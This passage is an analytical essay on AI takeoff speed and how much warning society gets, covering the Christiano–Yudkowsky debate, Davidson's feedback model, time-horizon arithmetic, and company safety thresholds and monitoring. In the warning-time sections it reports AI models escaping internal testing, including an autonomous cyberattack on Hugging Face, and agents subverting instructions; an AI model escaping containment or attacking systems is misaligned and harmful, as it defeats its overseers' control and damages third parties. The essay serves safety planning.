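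Unreliable agents can still speed up research. Suppose a task takes a researcher three hours, and checking an agent's attempt takes 15 minutes. If the agent succeeds 46% of the time and the researcher does the task by hand whenever it fails, the average time is 15 minutes plus 54% of three hours, or just under 1.9 hours, which makes the researcher 1.6 times as fast on these tasks. With a success rate of 25%, the researcher is 1.2 times as fast, and with 79%, 3.4 times as fast.

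OpenAI's results are compatible with a substantial speed-up today, although AI with these success rates would not make a whole research staff six times as fast. The results are stronger evidence against full automation in 2027, because a company that dismissed its researchers would have nobody to catch failed attempts or redo the work.

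## What each view predicts about takeoff speed

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Its speed depends partly on whether better AI speeds up research by more than the difficulty of finding the remaining ideas slows it down. So takeoff wouldn't necessarily be fast if progress came from breakthroughs, or slow if it came from small improvements.

### What "slow" means

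In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a takeoff slow if it lasted decades or centuries, moderate if it lasted months or years, and fast if it lasted minutes to days, according to AI Impacts. In his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*, Paul Christiano instead calls takeoff slow if world output doubles over some full four-year period before it first doubles within a single year.

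Even a slow takeoff would be very fast by historical standards. An economy that doubles in four years grows 19% a year, whereas one growing at 3% a year takes 23 years to double.

The test measures output rather than AI capability, and *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* points out that the two can diverge. Suppose AI produces 0.02% of world output and that its output grows tenfold every year, while everything else grows by 3%. If total output starts at 100, it reaches 103, 108, 129 and then 313 over the next four years. It more than doubles in the fourth year without having doubled over any earlier four-year period, so this takeoff counts as fast even though AI's output grew at a constant rate. If AI's output had only tripled each year, a four-year doubling would have come first.

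Tom Davidson, who modelled takeoff for the funder Open Philanthropy, measures it as the time AI takes to go from being able to do 20% of cognitive work to 100%. He estimates this time by dividing the required increase in effective compute (compute multiplied by the quality of the software) by its average growth rate, with both counted in factors of ten. If the required increase were 10,000-fold and effective compute grew tenfold a year, takeoff would last four years, or two if AI's help raised that growth to a hundredfold a year.

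In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, written before reasoning models appeared, Davidson gave these probabilities, assuming that AI reaches human level by 2100:

| Length of takeoff | From 20% to 100% of cognitive work in the world economy | From 20% to 100% of AI research | World economy, if human-level AI needs 100,000 times less compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 year | 25% | 10% | 40% |
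| Under 3 years | 50% | 30% | 70% |
| Under 10 years | 80% | 70% | 90% |

Takeoff looks shorter in the first column of probabilities than in the second because Davidson expects AI to automate its own research before the rest of the economy. By the time AI could do a fifth of all cognitive work, it would already be speeding up its own development. People sometimes disagree about takeoff speed only because they measure it from different starting points.

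### Christiano's weaker predecessors

Christiano argues that a slightly worse version of a technology is usually easier to build than the finished one and almost as useful, so when many firms compete, one of them will build the worse version first. If a company could raise $10 billion to train an AI capable of taking over the world, someone could probably have raised $5 billion six months earlier to train a weaker one that could still transform it, and earned enormous profits. The most powerful systems would therefore arrive in a world that weaker ones had already changed.

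This argument also holds if AI research advances in waves, because a new paradigm would have crude early versions too, and firms would have the same reason to sell them.

Christiano considers nuclear weapons the biggest historical exception to gradual progress, and the difference between humans and chimpanzees the best argument against his view. Human brains differ only modestly from chimpanzee brains, yet only humans build reactors. He replies that evolution did not select chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas AI developers are trying to make their systems useful, so he expects AI's usefulness to improve more evenly.

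### Yudkowsky's missing component

Eliezer Yudkowsky went through the essay almost line by line in an exchange with Christiano (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). He accepts that a very powerful AI will have predecessors but denies that they must have a proportionate effect. A system with 19 of the 20 necessary insights may achieve far less than 95% of what a system with all 20 would. He gives the example of the Wright brothers, who built earlier prototypes, but not ones that flew 80% slower.

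Yudkowsky's best example is a nuclear chain reaction, in which each generation of neutrons is k times as large as the last. Starting with a million neutrons, a reactor with k = 0.999 has about 45 left after 10,000 generations, while one with k 0.2% higher, at 1.001, has about 22 billion. Yudkowsky thinks AI that improves AI could cross a similar threshold. He also thinks human evolution suggests that a small change to a mind's design can open up many new fields at once.

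Some of his other examples are weaker. He asks where the company is that had 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas and a tenth of Amazon's market value. But customers and sellers tend to choose the biggest marketplace, so a near-copy of Amazon could fail even if its technology were almost as good.

Yudkowsky doesn't expect the economy to double in four years either. He expects it to grow by about 5% a year until AI kills everyone, because he argues that regulation and slow institutions will keep weaker AI from transforming it. For example, a vaccine that takes an hour to design instead of a day still has to go through the same trials and approvals.

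Events since 2021 have supported part of each position. Companies sold weaker language models years before agents could do a day's work, much as Christiano's argument implies. But American productivity is still growing at about its usual rate, which is far too slow for a four-year doubling of output. If AI overtook human AI researchers in 2027, as Lifland and colleagues expect, and world output doubled within a year soon afterwards, takeoff would be fast by Christiano's test, even though useful weaker systems had come first, as he predicted.

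### The Mathematical Olympiad forecasts

Yudkowsky and Christiano struggled to agree on a bet. A bet on rapid economic growth would have been awkward because, as Christiano admitted, Yudkowsky could hardly win it before 2045 unless the world ended.

Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed about how likely an AI was to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), an annual contest of six problems for school students. Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022) records their forecasts. Christiano gave less than an 8% chance that an AI would be able to win gold at any contest from 2022 to 2025, and less than a 4% chance that one would solve the hardest problem. Yudkowsky gave at least a 16% chance of gold.

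In July 2025 an experimental OpenAI reasoning model reached the gold medal standard at the International Math Olympiad. According to the company's description, quoted in Willison's (2025) *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, the model had two 4.5-hour sessions, like the human contestants, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language without tools or internet access. According to a comment under Christiano's post, Christiano confirmed that the forecast had come true. The model couldn't solve problem six, as Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI's IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math* notes, so the result didn't contradict his forecast about the hardest problem.

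Yudkowsky had given the outcome twice the probability Christiano had. Someone who had trusted them equally and judged them only on this forecast should now trust Yudkowsky's view twice as much as Christiano's. If AI had failed, the ratio would have moved only slightly, to 92:84 in Christiano's favor. Christiano proposed this kind of scoring but later conceded that it was too strong, since neither had thought carefully about the question.

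Before the result, Christiano wrote that a gold medal might raise his probability of a fast takeoff from 30% to 50%. But he thought it would be little evidence about whether progress is continuous in crowded fields, because few people had invested in automated theorem proving. Both men considered gold unlikely, but one commenter thought most people in deep learning would have put its probability above 16%. The result is good evidence that Christiano underestimated how soon AI would master hard mathematics. It is much weaker evidence about takeoff, because steady progress could also have produced it if that progress was faster than he expected.

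### Byrnes's new paradigm

Steven Byrnes argues in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) that takeoff could be sudden even if AI never improved itself. He thinks language models will never be able to do some things that people can, such as founding a company and growing it to $1 billion a year in revenue without help. The instructions for building the human brain fit in a fairly small genome, and much of the brain's outer layer, the cortex, repeats the same basic circuit. From this, Byrnes concludes that there is a fairly simple and much more powerful learning method that nobody has found yet.

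He guesses that it would take only 0 to 30 person-years of research to turn a version that seems irrelevant into a superintelligence, while the *AI 2027* scenario assumes millions. He also guesses that a single gaming graphics card would be enough to train and run a human-level system. AI companies already own vast numbers of more powerful chips, so whoever found the method could run a huge number of copies almost immediately.

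The transformer's full advantage over the LSTM took years to appear, partly because training runs took years to grow large enough to show it. A lab that found a similar method today would already have the chips for large runs, which makes it more plausible that the method's full advantage would appear quickly.

The guess about research effort is harder to accept. The brain is evidence that a better algorithm is possible, but not that the first version anyone builds will work nearly as well as the brain does. Three people built AlexNet, which transformed image recognition, but getting from there to general-purpose assistants took many more researchers and several more years. A reader of *Foom & Doom 1* also objects that Christiano's arguments apply to a new paradigm as much as to language models. Someone would probably get a mediocre version working first, and it would attract money and rivals.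 Byrnes's scenario requires that this version either look unimpressive or exist only briefly.

His premise that language models will stall has become less plausible since 2025, as they now help prove open conjectures. But OpenAI's agents still fail many of the company's own research tasks, so language models may lack the ability he says is missing.

### A model of feedback

Davidson and others express the idea of a threshold with an equation that economists use for research:

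dS/dt = S^(1−β) · L^λ

S is the quality of AI software, so it doubles when researchers find a way to get the same performance from half the compute. L is the amount of research labour. The exponent λ is usually below 1 because researchers duplicate one another's work. If λ is 0.6, doubling the staff speeds up research by only 52%. β sets how quickly new ideas get harder to find as the software improves. (The equation leaves out a constant that sets the units.)

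Dividing both sides by S gives the growth rate, L^λ/S^β. With a fixed human staff and β = 0.5, each doubling of S cuts the growth rate by 29%. To keep the growth rate steady, a lab would have to multiply its research labour by 2^(β/λ), or 1.78, for every doubling of S. If β were 0.75, the multiple would be 2.38. A steady trend in the past could therefore have depended on labs continually hiring more people.

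Now suppose AI does the research, so that L grows in proportion to S. Each doubling of S then doubles the labour, so growth speeds up if a steady pace requires 1.78 times as much labour and slows down if it requires 2.38 times as much. In general, each doubling of S multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β). The table assumes the first doubling takes four months.

| | λ = 0.6, β = 0.5 | λ = 0.6, β = 0.75 |
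|---|---|---|
| Change in growth rate per doubling | about 7% faster | about 10% slower |
| Length of the 5th doubling | 3.0 months | 6.1 months |
| Length of the 10th doubling | 2.1 months | 10.2 months |
| Total for ten doublings | 30 months | 67 months |

At a constant pace, ten doublings would take 40 months, so the acceleration in the left-hand column is fairly gentle. If λ exceeded β by 0.5, the ten doublings would take only 13 months. Progress speeds up when λ is larger than β, and a larger difference makes it speed up more.

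Nobody knows these numbers precisely. Estimates of past efficiency gains depend far too much on their assumptions to distinguish a β of 0.5 from 0.75. Anthropic's recent acceleration doesn't show whether λ exceeds β, because AI's share of the research there was rising, which can speed up progress for a while even if λ is smaller.

Taken literally, the left-hand column leads to infinitely good software in about five years. Genewein and colleagues call this hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate rises as the quantity grows. They expect practical limits to bend such a curve into an S-shape well before it reaches infinity, but they don't know when those limits would begin to matter.

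### Where a breakthrough enters the equation

A new paradigm could raise S suddenly. A tenfold improvement equals about 3.3 doublings and multiplies the subsequent growth rate by 10^(λ−β). S would keep the tenfold gain in both columns, but progress after the jump would be 26% faster than before it in the left-hand column and 29% slower in the right-hand column. The slowdown would occur because the jump would have used up more easy progress than the better AI researchers could make up for.

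A new paradigm could also lower β by providing new easy ideas. Suppose β fell from 0.75 to 0.5, with S and L measured relative to their values on the day of the change. There would be no jump, and the pace would at first stay the same. After ten doublings, progress would be twice as fast as at the start, whereas under the old paradigm it would have slowed to about a third of the starting pace. Byrnes mainly describes a rise in S large enough to complete takeoff in one step.

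### Compute, experiments and data

The equation leaves out the compute that researchers need for experiments. If labour and compute matter equally, as in the earlier example of Anthropic's speed-up, and a lab can't get more chips, doubling the number of AI researchers would raise research input by only 41%. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, each doubling of S would then make progress 13% slower instead of 7% faster.

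Better software could ease this limit by letting each experiment use less compute, but only if researchers can learn what they need from small experiments. Josephson doubts that they can, because the largest past gains came from methods that show little benefit at small scale. He estimates that these methods account for perhaps 99% of the cumulative improvement. Davidson objects that researchers can extrapolate from smaller models, and that algorithmic progress has not slowed even though few labs can afford the largest runs. Josephson replies that what leading labs call a small experiment may now use hundreds of top chips.

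Dependence on scale is a serious problem for the idea of an intelligence explosion driven by software alone. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that such an explosion would overcome data shortages, but acknowledges that scale-dependent methods could block it. If algorithmic progress were half as fast with training compute held constant, the ratio λ/β would effectively halve. Progress speeds up only when this ratio is above 1, and in the accelerating case it would fall from 1.2 to 0.6.

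Progress would still come as companies built more chips. *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* describes a slower feedback loop through the economy, in which better AI attracts more investment and speeds up hardware research. In Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal*, the "slow" view of takeoff depends on AI and robots automating the whole supply chain, including the physical work. Even on that view, the world becomes unrecognisable within years of AI automating science.

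Data could slow takeoff in other ways. AI companies now improve their data partly by paying experts to demonstrate their skills, which won't work once AI is better than the experts. AI would then have to produce better examples than any human has, perhaps by thinking about each one for a long time. AI also understands current methods partly because people have written millions of explanations and programs that use them. A method that AI had just invented would have none of these. Forethought calls the extra work needed to make up for this lack of data a "paradigm tax". Until that work is done, a breakthrough could make AI worse at the research needed to improve it.

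Forethought argues that these problems would lengthen each step by roughly the same proportion. If every doubling took 50% longer, the ten doublings in the accelerating case would take 45 months instead of 30, but each would still be shorter than the last. The argument is weakest where it assumes that the proportion stays constant. In the accelerating case, λ exceeds β by only 0.1, so if data became somewhat harder to produce with each step, acceleration could turn into deceleration.

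### Smooth and fast, or sudden and slow

Whether ideas arrive steadily is a separate question from whether feedback is strong. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* similarly distinguishes the speed of takeoff from its continuity.

| | Strong feedback: λ well above β | Weak feedback: λ below β |
|---|---|---|
| **Steady refinement** | Fast takeoff along a smooth curve | Slow takeoff, at a pace set largely by growth in chips and investment |
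| **Waves** | A leap, then rapid acceleration, perhaps after a long wait for the idea | Leaps with slow years between them, and a slow takeoff unless one leap covers most of the distance |

For example, suppose AI's software has to become a thousand times better to go from human level to far beyond it. If three breakthroughs each made it ten times better overnight, and they came eight years apart, takeoff would last 16 years from the first to the last. Small improvements with the gentle feedback in the accelerating case would produce the same gain in about two and a half years, and no single month would look like a breakthrough.

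Davidson's forecast belongs in the top left of the table. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* compares it to skiing down Mount Everest, where the slope is continuous but terrifying. In the version described there, AI goes from doing 20% of jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them in about three years, and becomes significantly superhuman within another year. Byrnes could be right about a sudden takeoff even if feedback were weak, because in his scenario most of the gain comes from a single discovery.

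## How much warning each view predicts

The speed of takeoff limits how long people have to prepare. Warning time is the interval between the first clear sign that a dangerous capability is coming and its arrival. If a capability arrives nine months after the first sign, a six-month response finishes three months early, while a one-year response finishes three months late. The useful warning is therefore the warning time minus the response time, counted from when someone recognises the sign.

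### From 27 hours to a working month

Kinniment and colleagues report a 27-hour time horizon for public models. If a model became dangerous at 167 hours, about a working month and a threshold chosen only to show the arithmetic, the horizon would have to grow by log₂(167/27), or 2.63 doublings. A jump worth two doublings would leave only 0.63 of a doubling.

| Path | Months to reach 167 hours | Left after a six-month response |
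|---|---|---|
| Steady, doubling every seven months | 18.4 | 12.4 |
| Steady, doubling every 3.6 months | 9.5 | 3.5 |
| Doubling every 3.6 months, plus a jump worth two doublings | 2.3 | −3.7 |

This is not a forecast, because nobody knows which horizon, if any, marks the start of danger, and METR's tasks are tidier than most real work. But the middle row shows that a smooth trend can still leave little warning if it is steep.

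The timing of the jump also matters. If it comes at the start, the horizon jumps from 27 to 108 hours, and anyone testing the models has 2.3 months to react to an obvious change. If it comes at the end, the horizon rises to about 42 hours over 2.3 months, which looks normal, and then jumps to 167 hours.

The advantage of a steady trend is that people can extend it years ahead without waiting for any particular model. But to get a warning from it, they also need to know which point on the trend line is dangerous.

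That point depends on how reliable the model has to be. If the danger required 80% reliability on month-long tasks, it would arrive seven to nine months later than in the table, because 80% horizons are four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. An attacker who can keep trying needs far less reliability. A model with a 27-hour horizon already succeeds at 17% of 167-hour tasks, assuming the slope of 0.6 used earlier to illustrate METR's formula. Five independent attempts would give it a 61% chance of succeeding at least once. That figure is probably too high, because real attempts often fail for the same reason. Even so, the warning period may be largely over for some kinds of misuse.

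### What can hide the first sign

If progress comes in waves, the next important method might look unimpressive when a lab first tries it. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the transformer's advantage over the LSTM is about 90 times larger at 10^22 FLOPs than at 10^16. A lab that ran only the small test would have no reason to recognise the result as an early sign, so in practice the warning would start with the first large training run. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* lists as a limitation that relevant capabilities and propensities "might change suddenly with scale".

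Steady refinement can also produce surprises, because a single skill can become useful while average scores barely move. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview could find software vulnerabilities on its own. The model was roughly six points above Anthropic's earlier trend, which gave little idea of how much this one skill would matter. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), 21 notable organisations disclosed around 1,500 serious vulnerabilities in June, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos. The disclosures don't show who or what found each flaw, but the timing suggests that AI found many of them. If so, the skill was having an effect across the software industry about two months after the announcement.

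Under either view, the public may not see the most capable models. In August Anthropic disclosed an unreleased system called Model 2, which SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) describes as more capable than Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had no plan to release it, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), but staff were using both models heavily for coding and other work. A chart of public releases would omit Model 2. The forecaster Peter Wildeford also points out, in a post quoted by Mowshowitz, that companies can run their models with far more compute than customers do. Companies may therefore see a capability in a model before its users can.

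A warning system that starts at a model's release can come too late, because unreleased models can do harm too. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, detected an autonomous cyberattack on its systems. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #78* that OpenAI traced the attack to its own models, which had escaped internal testing.

Finally, a jump in capability could go undetected because models become too capable for existing tests to measure. METR put its result for Mythos Preview "at the upper end of what we can measure without new tasks". The Decoder notes that only five of METR's 228 tasks took people 16 hours or longer. Anthropic says its own most concrete task-based tests have also begun to "saturate", according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

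METR has since added harder tasks, but each extension costs more than the last. To time two people on each of 50 month-long tasks, a tester would have to pay for 16,700 hours of skilled work, or about eight years of one person's time. Many people could share the work and finish within months, but at a 3.6-month doubling time, models would be able to complete longer tasks by then.

### Precursors and followers

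The best reason to expect more warning is Christiano's argument that somebody usually builds and sells a weaker version first. A weaker version can also cause a small accident before a stronger version causes a large one. The attack on Hugging Face was serious but far from a catastrophe, and it showed what such models could do.

Companies can respond to signs like this fairly quickly. Anthropic's models also escaped internal testing that summer. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes how Anthropic paused its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks while it built a classifier to monitor them. Within weeks, the company also extended its monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents. But a precursor helps only if it resembles what follows, and Yudkowsky's argument about missing components is a reason to doubt that it will.

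Slow adoption gives people more time to prepare for some dangers than for others. Mass unemployment requires many firms to reorganise, which takes years. A cyberattack requires only one attacker with a good model, and an accident inside an AI company can happen before any customer uses the model.

The time other developers take to match the frontier adds a further delay, during which defenders can see what attackers will soon be able to use. This delay matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because a developer can't withdraw one after discovering that it is dangerous.

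Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures an open-weight model's lag by counting the days since a publicly available closed model first matched its score. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177. Kimi's lag was 64 days when its weights came out in November, and it grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. Developers like to advertise the lag at release, which is when it is shortest.

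Other measures give somewhat longer gaps. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses METR's data to estimate a gap of 4.4 months. In cybersecurity, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found in October that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, matched the scores closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. If the same lag applied to Mythos Preview, an open-weight equivalent would have been due in October or November. Defenders used at least part of that time well. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic's partners were using the model to find and fix bugs before its public release.

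A new method might spread more slowly than an ordinary improvement, because rivals first have to work out what it is. But Epoch AI finds that OpenAI's o1, which introduced reasoning, led the ECI for only a little over three months. That was still the second-longest lead, after GPT-4's. As Raschka points out, all these lags are measured from public models, so the true gap to the frontier is probably longer. None of these lags offers protection from the leading company's own model.

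### Safety policies that assume gradual change

AI companies' safety policies usually set thresholds in advance. The company tests its models and adds safeguards or stops if a result crosses a threshold. This works if a model can't go from safely below the threshold to well beyond what the safeguards can handle between one test and the next. The table shows how much the time horizon would grow over different intervals.

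| Path | 30 days | Three months | Six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling every seven months | 1.10 times | 1.35 times | 1.81 times |
| Doubling every 3.6 months | 1.21 times | 1.78 times | 3.17 times |
| Doubling every 3.6 months, plus a jump worth two doublings | 4.8 times | 7.1 times | 12.7 times |

Suppose a company must have safeguards ready before a model reaches 167 hours, and it tests every six months. On the steady path, it should act once a test shows about 53 hours. To allow for the jump too, it should act at 13 hours, half the level public models have already reached. A company that planned for jumps would therefore have to act now, and few would accept that only because a jump is possible.

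Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, according to SiliconANGLE. It also tests models before release, so tests usually come more often than reports. Outside testers get little time, however. METR (2026) had ten business days of access to Claude Mythos 5.1 for its pre-release assessment, and it relied mainly on information Anthropic supplied, including scores on 212 benchmarks.

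Since July 2026, one of Anthropic's thresholds has concerned the pace of progress. Cotra explains that it has two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect progress in its models at twice the rate of the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much to the research. It must also be plausible that AI's contribution caused the speedup, rather than more compute or other inputs. In its filing for a share sale, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in METR's investigation, thinks Anthropic has already met it.

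A threshold of this kind suits gradual acceleration better than waves. If a new idea from human researchers suddenly made a model far more capable and the old pace then resumed, neither condition would be met, although the model might be much more dangerous. Even gradual acceleration takes time to detect. If reviewers need six months of scores to be confident that the pace has doubled, the models will by then have made what used to be a year's progress. The words "or expect" let Anthropic act sooner but leave the decision to the company's judgement. Other thresholds, such as the one for novel biological and chemical weapons, don't have this weakness because they are based on what a model can do.

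The August report shows how late a warning can reach outsiders. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version described the speed-up from AI as "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two. It thought this estimate more likely too high than too low, but said a speed-up above two was plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private version's leading indicators.

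In a review published on 5 November, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. These findings are consistent because an early-warning threshold is supposed to be crossed while the risk is still low. But the review came out 113 days after 15 July. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, frontier models' time horizons had probably doubled by the time outsiders could read the warning.

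METR also had unusually good access for this review. For an earlier review of the same report's section on misalignment, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had only Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions. Outside review was useful even with limited access. METR had already concluded in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the February report did not adequately support its claim that the risk was very low.

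The American government's arrangement also depends on release dates. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, according to *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026). On the steady path, the horizon grows by only about a fifth in 30 days, so the government would see roughly what the public was about to see. If testing took two weeks, as METR's did, about 16 days would remain for a response.

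The government can sometimes get more time by delaying a model's release. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI first limited GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" at the government's request, so that officials could assess it. But access before release gives no warning about models like Model 2, which a company uses but never releases.

### Precautions that hold under either view

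Some precautions don't require forecasting the shape of progress. Companies can secure their models against theft, run agents in sandboxes that limit what they can reach, and monitor internal use. They can review a new model before employees use it rather than before customers do. During a large training run, they can test at fixed multiples of compute instead of on fixed dates, so that a faster run gets more frequent tests. They can also give defenders early access, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview.

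These measures need checking as well as installing. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points to an eleven-month gap in the classifiers meant to catch chemical and biological misuse, which Anthropic hadn't noticed earlier. That gap is longer than the warning period on the steady path to 167 hours.

Better records would also help, especially where benchmarks no longer separate the best models. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes that companies track how researchers spend their time, how much the company spends on compute compared with staff, what permissions AI agents have, and how often those agents subvert their instructions. Companies could report the more sensitive figures to governments in confidence. No single figure would be conclusive, but several changing together could show, before any benchmark did, that AI was taking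 over research. Chan and colleagues also warn that institutions may not speed up along with AI, so a response that takes a government two years today may still take two years when models improve twice as fast.

This means precautions can be sorted by how long they take. In the example, a sign gives 9.5 months of warning on the steady path and 2.3 months with a jump. A company can wait for the sign before doing anything that takes a few weeks, such as pausing a risky training environment. Anything that takes more than 9.5 months, which includes most legislation, has to begin before the sign on either view. The disagreement about waves and steady refinement therefore matters only for responses that take between 2.3 and 9.5 months, such as building month-long tests or repairing widely used software. Even a one-in-ten chance of a jump justifies starting these early if being late would be more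 than ten times as bad as starting too soon.
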